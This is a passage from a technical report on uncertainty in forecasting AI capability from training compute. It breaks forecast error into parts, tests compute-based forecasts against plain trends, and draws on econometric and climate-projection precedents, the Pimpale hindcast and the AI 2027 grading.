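The forecaster links compute to the horizon using the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the Llama and Qwen families. The error of 0.75 in log10 compute then becomes an error of 0.454 × 0.75 = 0.34 in the log10 of the horizon, or a factor of 2.2. If algorithmic progress follows compute with their coefficient of 0.95, a compute shortfall also slows algorithmic progress, and the error grows to 0.454 × 1.95 × 0.75 = 0.66, or a factor of 4.6.

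These factors cover only the error in the compute projection.

### Four parts of the forecast error

Let x be the growth in log compute that actually occurs, and b the true elasticity. The log of the horizon then grows by b × x, plus or minus some scatter that compute does not explain. The forecaster knows neither x nor b and multiplies two estimates, each with its own error:

forecast = (b + error in b) × (x + error in x)

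Multiplying this out and subtracting what actually happens leaves four parts:

forecast error = x × (error in b) + b × (error in x) + (error in b) × (error in x) − scatter

Economists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, presented formulae for the standard error of a forecast whose inputs are themselves uncertain. With a single input, and errors that are independent and average out to zero, the variance is

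variance of forecast error = σ² + x² × s_b² + b² × s_x² + s_b² × s_x²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, s_b that of the estimated elasticity and s_x that of projected compute.

- **σ²** is the variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew the elasticity and future compute exactly.
- **x² × s_b²** comes from the elasticity. It grows with the square of x, so a slightly wrong slope does little harm over one order of magnitude of compute and much more over three.
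- **b² × s_x²** comes from the compute projection. The weaker the link, the less a bad projection matters.
- **s_b² × s_x²** arises because the wrong slope also multiplies the error in compute.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of almost 0.3 orders of magnitude, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for σ in the example. If the elasticity has a standard error of 0.1, that error alone would put algorithmic progress between about 1.6-fold and 26-fold a year, similar to the 2-fold to 37-fold that Whitfill and colleagues found.

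The table gives the standard deviation of each part after five years, in orders of magnitude. In the middle column, the forecaster knows how much algorithms will contribute. In the last column, algorithms follow compute, and the 0.95 is treated as exact.

| Source of error | Algorithms on a known path | Algorithms follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Elasticity | 0.33 | 0.63 |
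| Projected compute | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Product of the last two | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| All four together | 0.56 (a factor of 3.7) | 0.98 (a factor of 9.5) |

The combined error is less than the sum of the individual errors because independent errors partly cancel. The product term hardly matters here, but it would if both the elasticity and the projection were very uncertain.

The largest source of error depends on the forecast's horizon. If algorithmic progress follows a known path, errors in the elasticity and in the compute projection each contribute only about 0.07 after one year, far less than the scatter. After ten years, each contributes more than twice as much as the scatter. Success after one year therefore mostly reflects luck with the scatter and is little evidence that either the elasticity or the compute projection is right.

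Many published intervals leave out some of these terms. The textbook formula in Lin (2016), *Least Squares Prediction*, covers scatter and coefficient error but assumes the input is known. (Lin calls a forecast "conditional" when its input has to be forecast first, the opposite of the usage here.) Tashman, Bakken and Buzas (2000) complained that most business forecasting software offered only the standard formula, which makes intervals too narrow, mainly because it ignores errors in the projected input. Tashman repeated the warning in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models* (2018). Intervals that also omit coefficient error are narrower still. Ericsson and Marquez (1989), in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models*, found that practical applications usually omit it and count only future disturbances.

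In the last column of the table, the standard formula gives 0.70 instead of 0.98, so the interval is more than a quarter too narrow. Scatter alone gives 0.30, less than a third of the full error.

The coefficient term can also be larger than in the table. The example measures growth from today's level, but a forecaster who fits a line through past models has to measure from the centre of the data. *Forecast Basics*, in the EViews software manual, explains that forecasts become less certain the further the input moves from its past mean. If the data cover the last six years, their centre lies about three years back. Compute in five years' time is then 5.2 orders of magnitude from that centre, instead of 3.25 from today's level, and the error from the slope is 1.6 times as large.

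Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can separate the error due to the inputs from the error due to the link by rerunning the model with the actual inputs, as in the toy example at the start. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) did this for two models of the American economy in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*. They also isolated the effect of the ad hoc adjustments that forecasters make to their equations, a step worth copying for AI forecasting models when forecasters correct the results by hand.

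Errors from the inputs and from the link add up exactly in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one they also interact. Haitovsky and colleagues found these interactions inconsequential over the range they studied. AI forecasts cover a much wider range, so forecasters can't count on the same result. Taking logs makes a power law linear, but it doesn't do the same for models in which capability feeds back into research. In those models, an early error in compute changes the growth rate of everything that follows.

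### How input error grows with time

So far the error in compute has come entirely from a wrong growth rate. Compute can also depart from its trend because of one-off events, such as a delayed data centre or an unusually large funding round. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how these two kinds of error combine when a forecaster extends a trend. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the log of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The same mathematics applies to the log of compute:

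error after τ years = τ × (error in the growth rate) + sum of the τ yearly shocks

A wrong growth rate adds the same error in the same direction every year, so the total error grows in proportion to time. Independent shocks partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of time. If the forecast covers four times as many years, the error from a wrong rate quadruples, while the typical error from shocks doubles.

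The size of the shocks also determines how well anyone can know the growth rate. If a forecaster averages m past yearly changes, and each contains a shock with standard deviation K, the standard error of the estimated rate is K ÷ √m. Adding the two variances gives K² × (τ + τ²/m). K itself has to come from the same short record, and allowing for this gives Farmer and Lafond's formula:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

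Here K is the value estimated from the record. The two terms in the last bracket are equal when τ = m. Shocks therefore contribute more error than the wrong growth rate when the forecast horizon is shorter than the record, and less when it is longer.

Suppose the growth rate in the example is estimated from five yearly changes. Its error of 0.15 then implies yearly shocks of 0.15 × √5, or about 0.34 orders of magnitude.

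| Years ahead | From shocks | From the wrong rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.84 |

The correction for a short record, (m − 1)/(m − 3), equals 2 when m, the number of yearly changes, is 5. It multiplies the squared error, so the error after five years rises from 1.06 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, twice the original 0.75. With fifteen yearly changes and shocks of the same size, the error would be 0.94. A longer record helps if the growth rate was constant throughout, but if the rate changed partway, the older data bias the estimate of the current rate.

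Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies and found squared errors about twice as large as it predicts for independent shocks. This is probably because shocks persist, so a bad year makes another bad year more likely. Shocks to AI compute seem at least as likely to persist, since data centres take years to build and a cancelled project affects more than one year's growth.

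They also found that fast-improving technologies are more volatile, and their fitted line can be used to estimate the uncertainty in the price of computation. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, the line implies yearly shocks of about 0.11 orders of magnitude. With a fifteen-year record, the forecast error after five years is then 0.3 orders of magnitude if the shocks are independent and 0.4 if they are persistent. So even when the budget is known, the compute it will buy in five years is uncertain by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

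The formula is only a rough guide for spending, because Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, which depend on the efforts of many producers. A handful of companies decide how much to spend on frontier AI, so one company's board can break the spending trend, whereas no single producer could break the trend in solar panel prices.

### From an error in the level to an error in the date

People often want to know when AI will reach a given level. To convert an error in the level to an error in the date, divide by the growth rate:

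error in years ≈ error in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If algorithms follow compute, the horizon grows by 0.454 × 1.95 × 0.65 = 0.58 orders of magnitude a year. An error of 0.66 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.6, therefore equals only about 1.15 years of growth.

Dividing the compute error by the annual growth of compute, 0.75 ÷ 0.65, gives the same 1.15 years. The elasticity cancels because a steeper link magnifies the error and speeds up progress by the same proportion. This holds only if compute drives all of the progress. If algorithms improve at the same rate as before but independently of compute, a compute error of 0.75 shifts the date by only about seven months, because algorithms keep moving the horizon forward.

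The waiting time is the extra compute needed, in orders of magnitude, divided by the growth rate that actually occurs, so slower growth than forecast delays the date more than equally faster growth brings it forward. Suppose a capability needs 3.25 orders of magnitude more compute, which is the increase the forecaster expects in five years. The table gives the waiting time if growth matches the forecast, and if it is 0.15 orders of magnitude per year higher or lower.

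| Expected yearly growth | Years if the rate is right | Years if it is 0.15 higher | Years if it is 0.15 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (4.5-fold) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.45 (2.8-fold) | 7.2 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.30 (twofold) | 10.8 | 7.2 | 21.7 |

Slower growth makes forecast dates more uncertain for two reasons. A given error in the growth rate has more time to build up, and each order of magnitude of accumulated error shifts the date by more years. If the error in the rate is small and stays the same, halving the growth rate therefore quadruples the error in the date. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should move the range of dates later and widen it.

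If the range of possible growth rates includes zero, some of the forecast dates are "never", so an average date is meaningless. A median date still works as long as more than half of the cases reach the target.

Uncertainty about the time horizon needed to automate a job makes the date uncertain in the same way. A one-year horizon is about twelve times as long as a one-month horizon in working hours. If either could be the one needed, the date is uncertain by 1.9 years at the growth rate above, and by 3.8 years at half that rate.

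### When errors share a cause

The variance formula adds the parts as if each error were unrelated to the others. When two errors tend to occur together, their combined variance has a third term:

combined variance = s₁² + s₂² + 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂

where ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is as uncertain as compute, with an error of 0.75 orders of magnitude after five years. The horizon depends on the sum of the two logs, multiplied by 0.454:

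| Correlation | Error in effective compute | Horizon off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.8 |

When algorithms follow compute, the factor is 4.6, nearly the same as in the last row, because with a coefficient of 0.95 every error in compute produces an almost equal error in algorithms.

The two errors are likely to be positively correlated, because a financial crisis would cut budgets for chips, experiments and researchers together, and an unexpectedly useful model would raise all three. Cotra's 2020 forecast was too low on both spending and algorithmic progress, as her critics have emphasised, but this is weak evidence of a correlation because two independent errors would have the same sign half the time.

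Capability can also be correlated with the inputs. If models turn out better than the link predicts in the first year, investors may pay for more compute in the third, so scatter around the link leads to an error in projected compute. If algorithms follow a known path, a correlation of 0.5 between these two errors raises the total error from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 4.4. A forecaster who tests the inputs one at a time will miss this effect, because each test holds the others at their expected values.

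Some errors offset each other instead. Because compute and algorithms have grown together, a forecaster who credits compute with too much of past progress will credit algorithms with too little. If the elasticity is 0.1 too high and compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the forecaster overstates compute's yearly contribution to the log horizon by 0.065 and understates that of algorithms by the same amount. These errors cancel as long as compute keeps growing at that rate, but if its growth halves, the forecast is too low by 0.16 orders of magnitude after five years. Treating the two errors as independent makes the forecast look too uncertain when the trend continues.

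Errors in converting dollars to FLOP can also cancel. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues depends only on growth rates, so if they assumed chips twice as fast as the real ones in every year, their compute estimates would all double but the forecast would stay the same. An error that grew over time would not fully cancel.

### How noisy compute data flatten the link

The forecaster also needs past compute figures to estimate the elasticity, and for many models these are outsiders' estimates. Random errors in those estimates make the fitted line too flat. The models with the highest *estimated* compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated. These models are less capable than models that really used that much compute, so they pull down the right-hand end of the line. Underestimated models similarly pull up the left-hand end.

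If the errors are unrelated to true compute and to capability, the size of the effect is

estimated slope = true slope × variance of true log compute ÷ (variance of true log compute + variance of the errors)

Suppose compute estimates are typically off by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If true compute varies between models with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the estimated slope shrinks by only 8%. But a regression that controls for release date relies only on the variation in compute around its time trend. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, the slope shrinks by 36%, and a true elasticity of 0.454 would be estimated as 0.29.

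The progress that is wrongly not attributed to compute appears in the regression as an effect of time, which forecasters interpret as algorithmic progress. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms actually improve 4-fold a year, this regression would put algorithmic progress at about 21-fold a year. A forecast based on this estimate would badly understate the effect of a compute slowdown.

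Ho and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress when they regressed capability on compute and date together than when they fitted lines within model families. Noise in the compute data could account for part of the difference. The selection effects that Whitfill described could account for another part, which makes it hard to correct the slope for noise alone.

Measurement error can also leave out part of the true variation instead of adding noise to it. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, considers this kind of error, which could arise if someone filled a gap in the compute data with the typical value for models of that size and date. Such errors do not flatten the slope when they are in the explanatory variable, but under some conditions they do when they are in the outcome. The horizons that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from benchmark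 scores might be an example of such errors in the outcome, if the inferred values vary less than the real ones. A forecaster therefore needs to know what method produced the missing numbers, as well as how uncertain they are.

### When a projected input makes the forecast worse

With so much error in projected compute, it may be better to leave compute out. Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, found a simple condition for this. Adding a projected input makes a forecast worse whenever

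mean squared error of the projection > variance of the input

Suppose the forecaster knows the link exactly, with elasticity b. Using a projection of the input adds b² times the projection's mean squared error to the forecast's mean squared error. Leaving the input out amounts to assuming that it stays at its average, which adds b² times the input's variance. Because b² multiplies both terms, the projection improves the forecast only if its mean squared error is smaller than the input's variance, however strong the link is.

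Ashley tested macroeconomic forecasts from several sources and found that, with a few exceptions, forecasters would commonly have done at least as well using the economy's average growth rate as using professional projections more than a quarter or two ahead. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) added statistical tests of whether a projection meets this standard, which matter when there are only a few past projections to judge by.

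Compute has no stable average, so the condition needs adapting for AI. A forecaster who leaves compute out usually extends the trend in capability, which implicitly assumes that compute stays on its own trend. The relevant variance is therefore how far compute will stray from that trend, which in the example is 0.75 orders of magnitude after five years. A projection based on company plans improves the forecast if it is typically off by 0.5 orders of magnitude, but makes it worse if it is typically off by 1.0.

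Ashley also raised the possibility that the fault lies in entering the projection directly into the model. A weak projection can still help if the forecaster gives it only partial weight. Suppose its errors are unrelated to compute's true departure from the trend. With a typical error of 1.0, the best weight on the predicted departure is 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 1.0²) = 0.36. If the plans imply that compute will end up one order of magnitude below its trend, the forecaster should enter a value about a third of an order of magnitude below it. The typical error in compute then falls to 0.60, compared with 0.75 from ignoring the plans and 1.0 from fully accepting them. Choosing the weight requires some idea of how reliable the projection is, which is hard to get when companies have revised their plans every few months.

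Comparing published intervals can mislead. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend by three years without modelling its causes. They converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a range of about 12-fold. In the running example with algorithms that follow compute, the compute projection alone produces a 95% range of about 36-fold after three years. The plain trend looks more precise because its interval reflects only uncertainty about how fast capability has grown. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast ignores the causes of the trend and that the trend might slow. The risk of a compute slowdown affects both forecasts, but only the two-stage interval includes it.

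Ashley's condition also concerns only accuracy. It doesn't apply to a conditional forecast, such as one that assumes compute growth halves, because such a forecast needs no projection of compute.

### Point values, simulations and scenarios

Forecasters have three common ways to carry these uncertainties through a model. The simplest is to enter a single best guess for each uncertain quantity. In the example with algorithms that follow compute, this gives a horizon about 750 times as long after five years, but no indication of how far off that forecast might be.

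It is unclear whether the "best guess" of 750 is a median or a mean. Converting a central forecast in logs back to ordinary units gives the median, as Lin points out, and the mean is always higher. If the errors are normally distributed in logs with a standard deviation of 0.98, the mean is about 12 times the median, because a few very long horizons dominate the average. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish very different numbers, one reporting the median and the other the mean.

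A *Monte Carlo simulation* replaces each best guess with a probability distribution. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. Whitfill and colleagues got their interval for algorithmic progress from 10,000 such draws, resampling METR's data each time and varying the elasticity at random. For compute, they used *scenarios* (a few alternative paths), and their web app lets users enter any other path, in FLOP or dollars. The app converts dollars to FLOP on the assumption that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so scenarios entered in dollars don't cover the uncertainty in that conversion.

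| Method | Growth of the horizon in five years | Main uncertainty left out |
|---|---|---|
| Point values | 750-fold | All of it |
| Three scenarios, with compute growing 0.50, 0.65 or 0.80 a year | 160-fold, 750-fold or 3,500-fold | Errors in the link, scatter and how likely each scenario is |
| Monte Carlo with all four parts | 80-fold to 7,100-fold in about two-thirds of runs | Shared causes that nobody entered, and changes in the form of the link |

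Simulation is the only one of the three that covers all four parts of the error, but it can easily seem more precise than it is. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 50% has a sampling error of half a percentage point. More runs reduce that further but don't make the assumed distributions more accurate. If the programmer draws each input separately, the simulation also treats their errors as independent, so errors in opposite directions cancel more often than they would in reality.

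The shape of the distributions also matters. Suppose a forecaster is sure that compute will grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year unless there is a slump, in which case it will only double each year. If the chance of a slump is one in four, the standard deviation of the growth rate is 0.15, the same as in the running example. But growth can no longer exceed 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and a target 3.25 orders of magnitude away takes either 5 years or almost 11. A bell curve with the same standard deviation would assign most of its probability to growth rates that this forecaster considers impossible.

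Scenarios handle shared causes better, because a single scenario can include a slump in which spending, hiring and algorithmic progress all slow down. But it is hard to judge how likely such a combination is. If each of three inputs has a one-in-ten chance of being as low as in the pessimistic scenario, the chance of all three being that low is one in ten if they always move together and one in a thousand if they are independent. The outer scenarios in a set labelled "conservative, median and aggressive" could therefore be anything from plausible to nearly impossible.

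None of the methods covers a change that nobody has thought of. Ericsson (2000), in *Predictable Uncertainty in Economic Forecasting*, distinguishes between uncertainty that forecasters can predict and uncertainty that they cannot. All four parts of the error formula are predictable uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the link keeps its form. Trying a different form gives some idea of what the formula leaves out. The concave version of the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues added five years to the delay for a one-week horizon, more than most of the errors in the running example would add.

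A forecaster can also combine scenarios with simulation by writing a scenario for each major cause, such as a slump, a legal limit or continued growth, and running a simulation within each. The slump scenario can then include slower hiring and a weaker link as well as less compute, while the simulation covers the remaining uncertainty. If the forecaster publishes each scenario's results separately, readers who think a slump is more likely can give it more weight without rerunning the model.

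## Testing the two stages separately

Error formulas estimate in advance how far off a forecast is likely to be. Once the forecast date has passed, we can measure the actual error and use the ex post run to split it into two parts:

total error = input error + link error

input error = ex ante forecast − ex post forecast

link error = ex post forecast − actual outcome

The link error includes the scatter that no link could have predicted.

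The test also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a trend fitted to past scores. If the ex post forecast is no more accurate than the trend, knowing the true amount of compute didn't help. If the ex post forecast beats the trend but the ex ante forecast doesn't, the link between compute and scores is useful but the compute projection was too inaccurate to improve the forecast, which is the situation Ashley's condition describes.

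Suppose a capability index has been rising by 12 points a year while effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, so a forecaster uses a link of 12 points per order of magnitude. Company plans suggest that growth will speed up to 1.25 orders of magnitude a year. Over three years, the model then forecasts a gain of 45 points, and the trend gives 36. Here are three ways it could turn out:

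| Actual yearly growth of effective compute | Ex ante | Ex post | Trend | Actual gain | Input error | Link error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 45 | 27 | 36 | 30 | +18 | −3 |
| 1.25 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 33 | 0 | +12 |
| 1.75 | 45 | 63 | 36 | 45 | −18 | +18 |

When compute grows by only 0.75, the published forecast misses by 15 points, the trend by 6, and the link by 3. Someone who saw only the first two errors would conclude that modelling compute is useless, even though the link is more accurate than the trend. When compute grows exactly as projected, the link accounts for the whole error. When it grows by 1.75, the published forecast is exactly right, but only because two large errors cancel.

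The rerun has to use the model as it stood at the time of the forecast. A slope refitted to later data will match those data better simply because they were used to fit it. Few AI forecasts have been tested this cleanly. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model changed the estimate of current automation as well as the inputs, and comparisons of Cotra's projected inputs with the actual ones test only the input stage.

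### What a test with actual inputs can detect

Economists have worked out the statistics of such tests, because central banks often forecast inflation or growth for an assumed path of interest rates. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 2017, study models in which each variable depends on recent values of all the others. In their simplest example, the forecast of inflation one period ahead is

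conditional forecast = unconditional forecast + ρ × (assumed interest rate − interest rate the model expected)

where ρ measures how surprises in the two variables move together. If this forecast misses, the fault may lie in the model or in the assumed interest rate. Clark and McCracken therefore enter the interest rate that actually occurred, so that any remaining error reflects only the model.

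They emphasise that a model can be good at unconditional forecasts and bad at conditional ones. The value of ρ doesn't affect the model's accuracy as long as interest rates follow their projected path, so a model can produce a long run of accurate forecasts even if its ρ is badly wrong. Its estimate of the return to compute can also be badly wrong without affecting accuracy while compute stays on its trend.

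Their tests check whether the errors average zero, whether they are unrelated to the forecasts, and whether knowing the input improves accuracy as much as it should. In the simple example, if ρ is 0.5 and the surprises in both variables have the same variance, knowing the future interest rate should cut the mean squared error by ρ², or 25%. An improvement far from 25% is evidence against the model. This last check would suit AI forecasts, since a claim about how strongly compute drives capability implies how much knowing the true compute should improve a forecast.

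The tests need a lot of data. Clark and McCracken simulated a correct model, fitted it to 100 periods and tested it on another 100. With the usual critical values, a test that should wrongly reject the model 10% of the time rejected it 23% of the time for forecasts one period ahead and 36% of the time for forecasts four periods ahead. Clark and McCracken recommend using resampling to get the critical values instead. That helps, but AI forecasters still have far fewer than 100 forecasts to test.

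### Climate projections as published and as corrected

Climate scientists have applied the same idea to forecasts up to half a century old. A climate projection also has two stages. Future emissions and other influences determine the *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance, and a physical model turns forcing into warming. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2019) explain that a model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong temperature if modelers had assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million by 2020, as some did.

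In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001. As published, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed, to within the 95% margin of error. To test the physics separately, they divided warming by the growth in forcing, both in each projection and in reality. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. They didn't rerun the old models, but if warming is proportional to forcing, this comparison is equivalent to rerunning them with the actual forcing.

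The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The model also produced about 21% too much warming for a given forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. On a logarithmic scale, the error in forcing accounts for a bit more than half of the overestimate.

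Errors also cancelled in a real climate projection, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970. Its skill score is 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The model left out the time that oceans take to absorb heat, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. Hausfather and colleagues found the same combination in three other projections from the 1970s.

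I think the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections slightly overstates how much the correction helped. Five projections became consistent and Mitchell's became inconsistent, but the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. The correction helped projections with bad inputs and hurt those whose errors had cancelled out. Past forcing is also uncertain, which widens the margins and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

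AI forecasters would struggle to copy this test. A climate model links forcing to warming largely through physics, which doesn't change during the test, whereas a new training method can change the return to compute within a year. Hausfather and colleagues could use five temperature records and 1,000 versions of the forcing history, but leading AI developers no longer disclose how much compute they use to train their models. Warming has also had little effect on emissions so far, while better AI attracts investment almost immediately.

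Even in climate science, the correction fails when the assumed inputs are too far from reality. Hansen's low scenario had almost constant forcing after 2000 and was inconsistent with observations on both measures. Temperature responds to forcing with a delay, so the ratio between them means something different once forcing stops growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms also take some months to adjust to a change in compute, so in a rerun over a short period, this delay could look like an error in the link.

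### A hindcast of six methods

The closest thing to this test for AI is a *hindcast*, in which researchers fit a model to early data and use it to predict later data they already have. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods this way on 38 language models and six benchmarks.

Each method starts from a model's release date or from its training compute, adjusted for the balance of parameters and data. Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from that input with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict the model's general capability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that capability. Pimpale and colleagues measured general capability either as the common factor that best summarises a model's scores across benchmarks or as the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models'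 answers and vote for the better one.

The paper calls these four methods "two-step", but both steps belong to what this report calls the link. The hindcast used each model's own estimated compute rather than a projection, so the compute methods are ex post forecasts. The date methods serve as the plain trend.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and repeated this for the remaining groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, defined as those that no model with an earlier date (or less compute) had outscored. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) as a fraction of the full score.

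| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the common factor | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The best method started from the release date and went through the common factor, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Compute did slightly better than release date when there was no intermediate measure, but worse with either of the two intermediate measures.

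This is a problem for anyone who forecasts from compute, since compute predicted less accurately than release date even though the forecaster knew the compute in advance. Release date probably did better because later frontier models have both more compute and better algorithms, while compute alone leaves out the algorithms. A curve fitted to older models predicts the same score for a new model as for an old one with equal compute, which is too low if algorithms have improved. The omission is large, because Ho and colleagues attributed slightly more than half of the progress at the frontier to algorithms.

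Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all the models in the later groups, not just the frontier models, the error was 0.102 using compute and 0.146 using release date. Developers often release small and large models together, so release date doesn't distinguish them. This matters less at the frontier, where nearly all the models are large.

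The hindcast shows that date alone predicts frontier scores well a few months ahead, but not that compute is unimportant. A fairer test would have compared date with effective compute, or with compute and date together, but none of the six methods uses either. Frontier compute also kept growing during the test period, which favours forecasts based on dates.

I also wouldn't read much into the exact ranking. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the frontier results are noisy because there are so few models. The two columns probably don't cover the same models, since a small, efficient model can be on the frontier for its compute without being on the frontier for its date. Compute through Elo had an error of 0.197, almost twice that of the other two compute methods, which suggests how unstable such results can be.

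### Predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues based their published forecasts on release date and Elo, the second-best method in the hindcast. They used it because developers had stopped disclosing training compute for most frontier models, while almost all of those models had an Elo rating. The forecasts therefore don't use compute, and checking them tests only the trend in Elo over time and the curve from Elo to benchmark score.

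They made one forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research engineering, and two each for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The lower forecast in each pair applies to a simple agent with a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages, and the higher one to the best publicly reported result. In their data, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

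| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best public agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |

The 87% prediction was too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%. Participants in a forecasting survey had also predicted too high a score, 88%.

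Part of the miss may be due to the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, the 27.6% that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, but Pimpale and colleagues had fitted a curve that rises to 100%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Epoch AI labeled the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. A miss of six points is weak evidence about the forecasting method when the benchmark has errors this large.

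The other three forecasts in the table can't be checked as cleanly. The 54% forecast is for one particular agent, so a leaderboard score from a more elaborate system can neither confirm nor refute it. The same is true of the 55% forecast for Cybench.

### Cost forecasts with production known in advance

Researchers who study the cost of technologies have compared the same two kinds of forecast with much more data. One uses *Wright's law*, which holds that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both on 51 products, from beer and aluminium to solar panels and computer memory.

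They fitted each method to six years of data, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this for every possible starting year. The Wright's law forecasts used actual production over the forecast period. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly more accurate than the plain trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

Cumulative production grows so smoothly that it can nearly stand in for time, because one good or bad year barely changes the course of a running total. For solar panels, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.1209 a year if production keeps growing at its past rate, and the trend in cost over time alone gives 0.1213.

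Lafond and colleagues' formula shows when production data would help more. If the random shocks to cost are independent from year to year, then

expected squared error = K² × (τ + (τ² ÷ m) × g² ÷ (r² + v))

Here K is the size of the yearly shocks, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes. Cumulative production grew at an average rate of r in the past, with variance v, and will grow at rate g. If growth never changes, v is zero and g equals r, and the formula reduces to Farmer and Lafond's error formula for a plain trend. With a larger v, a forecaster can estimate the effect of production on cost more precisely. The variation in growth shrinks the second term by about 15% for solar panels and by 0.2% for ethylene, a basic chemical whose production grew very steadily.

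Training compute can grow less smoothly than cumulative production because it isn't a running total. With the growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and yearly shocks of 0.34 used earlier, the second term shrinks by about a fifth. That would be a modest gain, and errors in projecting compute could easily erase it.

The plain trend becomes less accurate when compute growth changes. Suppose a developer's R&D compute has been quadrupling every year and then only doubles each year for five years. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that the horizon grows 0.89% for each 1% of R&D compute, the plain trend's forecast ends up about 22 times too high, while their formula has no such bias. Lafond and colleagues similarly recommend the plain trend for business as usual, because it is simpler and almost as accurate, and Wright's law when people can decide to change production.

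That recommendation assumes that production causes costs to fall, which they don't claim to have established. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may be part of the reason production rises. Causation may also run both ways between AI investment and capability.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, from April 2025, made specific predictions about both compute and capability, so it lets us compare the two stages in a single forecast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, and it put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

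That number depends on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned compute, gives 75% (the median is 84%). The group instead sorted the predictions into categories and combined those, which gives 58% to 66%. It did this because it considered compute a less direct sign of AI progress, and because most of its uncertainty is about what level of capability a given amount of compute will produce.

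Compute growth was mostly on pace while several measures of capability lagged, which suggests that the main error was in the link between compute and capability. For example, the scenario projected that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

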